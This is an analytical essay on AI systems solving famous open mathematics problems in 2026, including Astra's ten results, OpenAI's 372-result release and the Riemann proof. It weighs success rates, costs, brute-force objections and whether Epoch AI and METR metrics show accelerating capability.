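On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers an unusually wide range of fields.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Error-correcting codes | Much tighter limits on the size of a code that can tolerate a given amount of error |
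| Group theory | Proof that non-sofic groups exist (groups that finite rearrangements can't imitate closely) |
| Operator algebras | Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them |
| Circuit complexity | Higher minimum costs for computing the permanent, a standard test function |
| Quantum games | Proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
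| Lattices | Proof that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem, which is related to cryptography, is hard to compute |
| Convex geometry | The largest volume of certain shapes that contain only one grid point, in every dimension |
| Ramsey theory | A faster-growing lower limit for an Erdős problem about triangles in coloured networks |
| Extremal graph theory | Results on two Erdős problems about networks that avoid given patterns |

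People prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then formalised all ten arguments in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison read the figure as up to $2,000 per problem. Either amount is far less than a mathematician's salary for the years people had spent on some of these questions.

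Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, spent a couple of years on the quantum games problem as a graduate student and proved a weaker version in 2016. In July 2026 he tried GPT-5.5 on the full problem without much progress. Astra's proof starts where his paper left off and gets past the obstacle with techniques from another field. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes Yuen's account.

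The range of fields is strong evidence that the skill extends across mathematics, well beyond the combinatorics and number theory of the Erdős problems. One success in a field shows that a model can sometimes do research-level work there, however many failures went unreported. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" but did not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems. Ten successes could have come from 20 attempts or, at the 2.5% rate of DeepMind's agent, from 400. The writer for Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

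OpenAI hadn't reported how its earlier models did on the same problems either. Levent Alpöge, who had used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, ran the model on the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within about a day. A publicly available model could therefore already do much of what had looked like a leap by Astra, if somebody asked it the right question. The test favored Claude, though, because Alpöge gave it only problems that Astra had just shown to be solvable.

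Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) reports how many of 68 unsolved Erdős problems AI models could solve. Bloom chose problems that he considered both important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models solved none.

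These scores are probably somewhat low as a measure of mathematical ability. Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but the formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The list also leaves out problems of similar quality that AI had already solved, roughly three to five by Bloom's estimate.

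Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five of the 68. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried and the other three only sometimes. The cheapest successful runs for the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Like the $1,600 figure, OpenAI's figure of $2,000 leaves out every problem that Astra failed to solve.

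## September to December 2026: famous problems solved in large numbers

Between September and early December 2026, AI systems settled two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and several conjectures that researchers had assumed to be true in other work.

| Date | Problem | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Navier-Stokes (a Millennium Prize problem) | The equations of fluid flow can break down | An internal OpenAI model |
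| 6 October | 372 problems across mathematics | Full or partial solutions | An internal OpenAI model |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | OpenAI's AI and, separately, an internal Claude model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (a Millennium Prize problem) | True | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming | An algorithm exists | OpenAI's AI |
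| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | False | OpenAI's AI |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | An internal OpenAI model |

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that OpenAI's model answered it using millions of dollars of computing. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced an important variation, which shows that a singularity can arise even when no outside force pushes the fluid (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*).

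The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a kind of problem that SAT solvers work on. Each clause has at most three entries, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Earlier methods had cut the time to about 1.31ⁿ, but the hypothesis was that no method could get below cⁿ for some fixed number c greater than 1. At about the same time, models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that do, which was a surprise. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core of its algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, and credits an internal Claude model working with no human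 input.

That refutation left P versus NP open. P versus NP, also a Millennium Prize problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A running time of 2^√n, for instance, grows more slowly than exponentials such as 1.01ⁿ but faster than powers such as n¹⁰⁰, so a 3-SAT algorithm that fast would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis without showing that 3-SAT is easy. Quanta Magazine still described P versus NP as open on 3 December.

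Linear programming maximises a quantity such as profit under limits that are all weighted sums. Earlier efficient algorithms needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits. In November, OpenAI released an efficient algorithm whose number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, called these the two big open problems of her subject in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

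The December result concerns "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary one, but never without leaving a crease somewhere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct such spheres, with the main result proved in Lean.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The release of 6 October is the most useful item in the table for judging ability, because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups itself. Quanta Magazine later counted 377 results.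 OpenAI's grouping gives a success rate of 372 ÷ 4,000, or about 9.3%.

But not all of the 372 results are full solutions, so the success rate depends on what we count as success. OpenAI said each one either resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

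| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The bottom row may include special cases, so the number of problems that were both fully solved and completely checked by 10 October could be lower than 156. Nobody had confirmed by then that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs.

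OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors within a day and had repaired 14 others by 10 October. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for mathematics at this level. More errors probably remain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The mathematician Henry Wilton expected reading and checking all the proofs in his area to take months.

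Those errors would have to be very common to change the overall success rate much. About 216 results had no complete Lean proof. If a fifth of them were wrong (a hypothetical figure, far above the share withdrawn so far), removing those 43 or so results would lower the success rate from 9.3% to 8.2%.

How OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems matters more. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Wilton complained that the company hadn't shared how it selected them or how often the model failed. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint. The total of about 4,000 partly answers the question about failures, since it implies that the model produced nothing publishable on about nine problems in ten. It doesn't show whether the problems were picked because they looked suitable for AI, as Google DeepMind's team did with its integer-sequence conjectures. OpenAI had also reported a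 45% success rate with an earlier announcement. Because the two tests didn't use the same problems, the fall from 45% to 9.3% reflects the choice of problems more than the model's ability.

Outsiders can examine little of how the model worked. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues note that only those ten results were published with their prompts.

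### How wide the range was

Astra's ten results in August covered ten subjects, and the October release had many more results in each. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, plus 26 selected from areas such as logic, probability and quantum computing. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked at the group theory part of the list and found almost all the major open problems in the field.

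Some of the problems are easy to state. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. A pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough. One of the October papers proves that five are not, so the answer is six or seven.

Another result concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for a table with n rows, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. The model found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 for the record method from 2024.

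Matrix multiplication algorithms like this one usually save time only on matrices far too large for any computer. A practical improvement would be valuable to AI companies, because training AI consists largely of multiplying matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. His example was a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. It replaces a factor of log n in the running time with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would save less than one part in a billion, even if the new algorithm added no other work. The result matters because it breaks a limit that had stood for decades. Aaronson still expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results would find practical uses for some of them.

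The model also answered a question about equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and others in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this general type, whether a whole-number solution exists. The usual plan for extending that result to fractions required a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof extends the result without such a formula.

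That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. The 372 results are therefore not all independent, and an error in one paper can invalidate others.

Several mathematicians recognised their own methods in the papers. Roman Sauer's favourite trick replaces a smooth shape with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The model used the trick to solve two problems that Sauer said were as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

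This is good evidence that the model can recognise where a method from one part of mathematics will help in another, which EQP could not do. It also fits Epoch AI's observation in July that AI's best results applied known techniques, although the October papers include new tools as well.

### From the edge of the strip to the centre line

The most celebrated October result was a partial answer to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros are complex numbers, so each has a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that for all of these, the real part is exactly ½.

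Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip, and these regions narrow higher up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip in total. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis.

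The position of the zeros controls how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Up to a number x, the October result limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). Take x = 10²⁴. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below it. The October result guarantees an error of at most roughly 10²¹, or about 5% of the total, and the full hypothesis lowers this to roughly 10¹². (Both figures leave out smaller factors.)

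Alpöge and Claude had the full proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Alpöge published it on 20 November as a four-page paper and 17 million lines of Lean. It proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which says the same about the zeros of a family of related functions. These functions describe how the primes are distributed by their remainders when divided by a fixed number. For example, every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the generalised hypothesis implies that the four endings remain almost equally common however far one counts.

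The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, checked the code within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland's own verification files, which he posted on 22 November. These checks apply only to Alpöge's code, not to a separate draft on the hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

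Alpöge tried to get Claude to write out the argument in ordinary language. The attempts came to more than 250,000 pages, and he didn't release them because he considered them unreadable. At two minutes a page, reading them would take about four years of full-time work. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that the code basically contained all the number theory of the last fifty years. Alpöge expects others to quickly simplify the proof enormously.

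#### What Alpöge contributed

Almost all the October results came from a simple prompt to a model. The Riemann proof took repeated attempts, and according to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in bringing them closer to the result. Alpöge says he could not keep up with Claude towards the end, and he published the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

It is hard to judge from this how much the steering mattered. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which had just sold shares to the public, so he isn't a disinterested witness to what the model did. The division of credit depends on his account, even though the proof can be judged without it. One way to test the effect of the steering would be to give the same model the problem with a generic prompt, as Alpöge did with Claude Fable 5 on Astra's ten problems. This would still be easier than the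 original task, because the model's users would know that the hypothesis is true and that a proof exists.

The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone. The October release is better evidence about the model alone, but most of its problems are less famous. The Exponential Time Hypothesis result comes closest to being a famous problem solved by a model alone, since Anthropic reports that its model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

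### Counting by importance

Many of the early Erdős successes were on minor problems, and a long list of solved problems could still consist mostly of minor ones. Two rankings help to check this.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to judge which of two problems is more important. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a ranking of 1,273 problems, and the site publishes the top 500. By this list, the October release includes proofs on 90 of the 500 most important problems. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking isn't a consensus of experts. Asking AI models to judge the importance of problems that AI models have solved is also slightly circular, although the comparisons come from several companies' models. Another difficulty is that partial results on famous problems are common, with 243 of the 500 labelled "subcases solved".

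djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, took a different approach and ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. This is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

This ranking doesn't rely on a machine to judge importance, but it also favours problems that have convenient names or whose answers other theorems assume, because papers mention them more often. This raises the rank of both the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, such as the Riemann hypothesis, so it measures what happened to mathematics more directly than what AI can do alone. But a bias in the ranking can't easily explain the jump from a record of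 four a year to 32 in half a year, because the same ranking applies to the earlier period. Whether the jump means that AI is improving faster is a separate question.

djbinder's data also bear on Timothy Gowers's suspicion in May that AI might be better at finding counterexamples than at proving general statements. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and about a quarter of the results that people had found over the past decade. In the October release they made up 78 of 372, or 21%. Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away, and he was right.

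The most famous results more often involve finding an object with some surprising property. Leaving aside the October release, most of the results in the first table supply one: a flow that breaks down, two fast algorithms, a set of polyhedra and an exotic sphere. The Riemann hypothesis is the exception. But constructing an object isn't always easy. Someone who writes down a fast algorithm for 3-SAT still has to prove that it works on every input, and testing candidates doesn't prove that.

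### Is it brute force?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still attribute them to the enormous amounts of computing AI companies used. The 2016 SAT solver settled its question by working through at least a million cases. If the systems of 2026 similarly work through large numbers of possibilities in words, their success reflects the companies' budgets more than the models' ability.

The description fits Navier-Stokes fairly well. OpenAI ran a team of about 10,000 agents on the problem, enough to try thousands of ideas at once when only one needed to work.

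The October results were much cheaper. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of them came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI said the average result used roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing between $100 and $1,000.

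| | Navier-Stokes | Average October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Computing cost | Millions of dollars | Roughly $100 to $1,000 |
| Human prompting | Not comparable | Usually a single prompt |

At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours in total. A team of 10,000 agents would use that up in about seven minutes, if an hour of one agent's work costs about as much as an hour of ChatGPT Pro, so large teams can't have produced more than a few of the October results. One of those few is probably the partial Riemann result, which OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure.

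The token budget also limits how much blind searching the model could have done. At 800 tokens a page (a rough guess), the 62-page proof about equations in fractions has about 50,000 tokens. The model could write out a proof of that length 400 times with 20 million tokens, and only 20 times with 1 million. Picking sentences at random would not produce a correct 62-page argument in 400 tries, or in any number of tries that a computer could make, so the model's success must depend mostly on the quality of its guesses.

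OpenAI's average leaves out the failures. If we assume that each of the 4,000 problems cost as much as a successful one, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $10,800 per result. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the years people had spent on many of the problems. On the same assumption, the whole October release may have cost about as much as the Navier-Stokes result alone.

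One of the better versions of the objection correctly says that OpenAI used brute force on the list of problems instead of on each problem. It tried 4,000 and published the 372 it solved, so the 9.3% success rate matters more than the number solved. But trying more problems doesn't make any one of them easier, and a program that could never solve a research problem would have solved none of the 4,000.

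The other objection is that the brute force happened earlier, in training. The three hours of computing don't include the model's earlier practice. AlphaProof needed 80,000 chip days of reinforcement learning before it attempted the 2024 Olympiad problems, and a model that has attempted a vast number of other problems has already done much of the searching. But we don't usually call a mathematician's proof brute force just because it followed twenty years of study. The important question is whether the practice gave the model a skill that works on new problems. The October results show that it did within mathematics, but they can't show whether it also did in work where nobody can check millions of practice attempts.

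Computing power also has not made every mathematical task easy. In November, Quanta Magazine presented a race to find elliptic curves of high rank as an example of AI's current limits. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are rare.

### What people had expected

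Mathematicians who followed AI closely were surprised more by the speed of progress than by its direction. Xiaolei Wu wrote that he had expected a day like 6 October to come, but perhaps a year later. He had often asked ChatGPT, without success, about one of the problems on the list, whether Thompson's group F is amenable. Tim Santens had considered the partial Riemann result "complete science fiction".

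Terence Tao called that result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" on the mathematics podcast Numberphile. He guessed that people and AI, working together, might settle the full question by 2050. Alpöge and Claude published their proof within weeks. Tao was right about the collaboration but far too cautious about the date, although "might by 2050" allows for an earlier answer. He was also one of the best-informed people anyone could have asked, so knowing a problem very well evidently doesn't help much in predicting when AI will solve it.

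Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was solved about six weeks before that deadline. One miss proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Under the odds formula, the result would triple the odds favoring someone who had said 30% over the superforecasters, which is noticeable but not decisive. The miss counts for more alongside the forecasts for the MATH test in 2022 and Olympiad gold in 2025, which were also too low. These forecasts aren't independent, though, because many forecasters read the same evidence and copy one another's assumptions.

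The Riemann proof left four of the seven Millennium Prize problems open, including P versus NP, and experts disagree about how long that problem will stay open. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. Fortnow also believes they differ, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published in December, he saw no good approach to proving it and stood by an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

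## Whether the burst of 2026 means that AI is improving faster

The number of famous problems in djbinder's count jumped from a record of four in a year to 32 in six months. This may reflect acceleration, but it could also come from more attempts, or from steady progress if the problems are of similar difficulty.

### How steady progress can produce a surge

Suppose there are 300 open problems whose difficulty for AI follows a normal distribution, with many of middling difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard. AI solves every problem below its own level and none above it, and its level rises by one standard deviation of problem difficulty every six months.

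| Time | AI's level compared with the average problem | Total solved | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 standard deviations below | 7 | |
| 6 months | 1 standard deviation below | 48 | 41 |
| 12 months | Equal | 150 | 102 |
| 18 months | 1 standard deviation above | 252 | 102 |
| 24 months | 2 standard deviations above | 293 | 41 |

Ability rose by the same amount in every half-year. But someone who saw only the first year, with 41 new solutions and then 102, might conclude that AI was accelerating, while someone who saw only the second year might conclude that it was slowing down.

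A surge of solutions would be good evidence of acceleration if the difficulty of open problems were spread evenly, because steady improvement would then produce solutions at a steady rate. Nobody has measured that spread, but it probably isn't even at the easy end, because people have already solved the easy problems. In that case, a steadily improving system would solve almost no open problems until it came close to the level of human experts, and then it would solve many in a short time.

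### More attempts, and cheaper ones

OpenAI's October release contained about 234 full solutions, 26 times the nine that Google DeepMind's agent had found in May. OpenAI made 11 times as many attempts, and its success rate was 2.3 times as high. The comparison is crude because the two lists differ, but it suggests that the increase came more from the additional attempts than from the higher success rate.

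Some problems may have stayed open only because nobody had given them to a model. Mowshowitz reports that after Astra proved that non-sofic groups exist, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove it too, in ordinary chat windows.

Companies are also spending more. Anthropic spent $100,000 on a single search for cryptographic weaknesses, a few days before OpenAI published Astra's ten results (Willison, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling.

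Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for MATH test problems and only 3.2-fold for the 2024 AIME. Better hardware explains little of a 13-fold fall, since chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the fall must come from more efficient models and software, or from lower profit margins.

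The effects of these trends multiply. If a company's budget for open problems grew fourfold in a year and the cost of an attempt fell 13-fold, it could make 52 times as many attempts of the same quality, even if its best model had not improved.

### What acceleration would look like

If AI's ability is improving faster, its scores on a scale that covers many levels of difficulty should rise at an increasing rate, because such a scale corrects for the bunching of problems in the example. A rising success rate on a fixed set of problems, at a fixed cost per problem, would rule out extra attempts and extra spending as the cause. AI's progress in other fields should also speed up at about the same time, since it would be a coincidence if their problems bunched at the same level of difficulty as those in mathematics.

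Tests on fixed sets of problems are still rare. The rise from 9% to 30% on the 492 integer-sequence conjectures shows that models improved between May and August, but detecting acceleration takes results from at least three dates. Even three might mislead, because the success rate on a fixed list can accelerate while ability rises steadily, as it does in the example when it goes from 2% to 16% to 50%.

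### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *How much has discovery accelerated?* in August 2026. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every relevant data series they could find in the public record of discoveries and looked for acceleration, in the form of a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

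The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's show any sign of AI involvement. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. Flaws that attackers are known to have used increased by 10% in half a year in one database, compared with 45% for all disclosures. However, attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

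The surge in vulnerabilities is as ambiguous as the one in theorems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI studied how much of the change was due to the model. According to againstmoloch's summary of the study in *AI Radar #31*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of past trends at turning flaws into working attacks, but how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget is less clear.

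In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted to arXiv, the main preprint site, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from older lists of open problems in 2026. Two were on the mathematician Ben Green's list, which had previously seen just under two solutions a year from all sources. The Erdős list seemed to show a speed-up too, but its dates mark when the website changed a problem's status, sometimes years after somebody had solved it. Solutions to Erdős problems also increased in 2024, and Cunningham and Rush couldn't explain why.

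Seven series on algorithms showed no clear acceleration. Stockfish, a chess program, has improved by about 50 points a year on the standard chess rating scale since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five of the record-setting improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

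Cunningham and Rush were puzzled that progress on algorithms lagged, because AI systems had already set records on individual optimisation problems. They suggest that people spend more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, AI may suit some fields better than others, and the data may be worse in fields where progress looks slow. AI companies may also keep their own algorithmic discoveries secret. If so, the public record would omit the discoveries that matter most for building better AI.

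One of the seven series, matrix multiplication, has since changed. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent of n in its running time by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's October method lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. The flat lines of August are therefore no longer good evidence that AI contributes little to algorithms, though a single jump doesn't establish a new rate of progress.

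### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Counts of discoveries depend on what people try. The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to a measure of ability, because it combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark can't show a long trend because, as Epoch AI notes, models usually reach its maximum score within one to three years.

The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It also gives each benchmark a steepness a, which is high if a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score. The expected score is

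1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together. Old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough models in between took both sets. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, models at 122, 136, 150, 164 and 178 would score about 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. The models are evenly spaced, but the scores rise quickly in the middle and slowly at the ends, as the number of solved problems did in the first example. The index is designed to remove this distortion.

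According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points a year on the index since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. This is acceleration in the sense used here, but it happened about two years before the burst of theorems.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, including an index built only from mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Some curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well, so the data didn't rule out continuing acceleration.

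Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI points out that developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions, and that the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The 2024 speed-up may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

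#### The scores of November 2026

In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September implied a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from about 164.5 to 174. The new record was about five months ahead of the trend and almost exactly at the top of the range. If the trend were steady, only about one model in 20 would score that high.

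From June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, to November, the best score rose at about 27 points a year, roughly double the usual rate. Part of this rise was catching up, because no new model beat Fable 5 before mid-August, by which time the record was two points below the trend line. The best score also rose at about 27 points a year from October to December 2025 and then returned to its earlier pace, but that spurt lasted two months rather than five.

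On 4 November Epoch AI also changed the statistical method behind the index, so the new scores may not be exactly comparable with September's trend line. Its summary of trends, updated the next day, still gave the trend as 14 points a year.

Points on the index are equally large only if the assumed curve is right for every benchmark, and another plausible curve could stretch or shrink parts of the scale. Many of the harder benchmarks introduced around 2024 test the mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning that reasoning models are trained to do, so part of that year's speed-up may come from the choice of tests. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the top two models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

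### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures progress in units of human working time. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on each task and has a model try each one six times. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually needs much less time.

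In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated how quickly the horizon doubles. The answer depends on which models the estimate includes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Even with a constant doubling time, each year adds more hours than the one before. Whether this counts as acceleration depends on the unit. A task that takes a person 20 hours isn't obviously twice as hard as one that takes 10, and the time people need tends to grow steeply with difficulty. A falling doubling time, which the table shows, is a better sign of acceleration.

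But the choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. The January revision added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. This barely changed the estimate for all models since 2019, but it cut the estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Whether a model is above the trend also depends on the success rate required. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was slightly above the trend for tasks it completed 50% of the time, but on the trend or slightly below it for tasks it completed 80% of the time.

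Models soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reports that the best time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the researcher's forecasts for the year seemed too low. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were hard enough.

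On 20 November, METR released a harder set, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially. It also gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier plot, close to the 131 days in the table.

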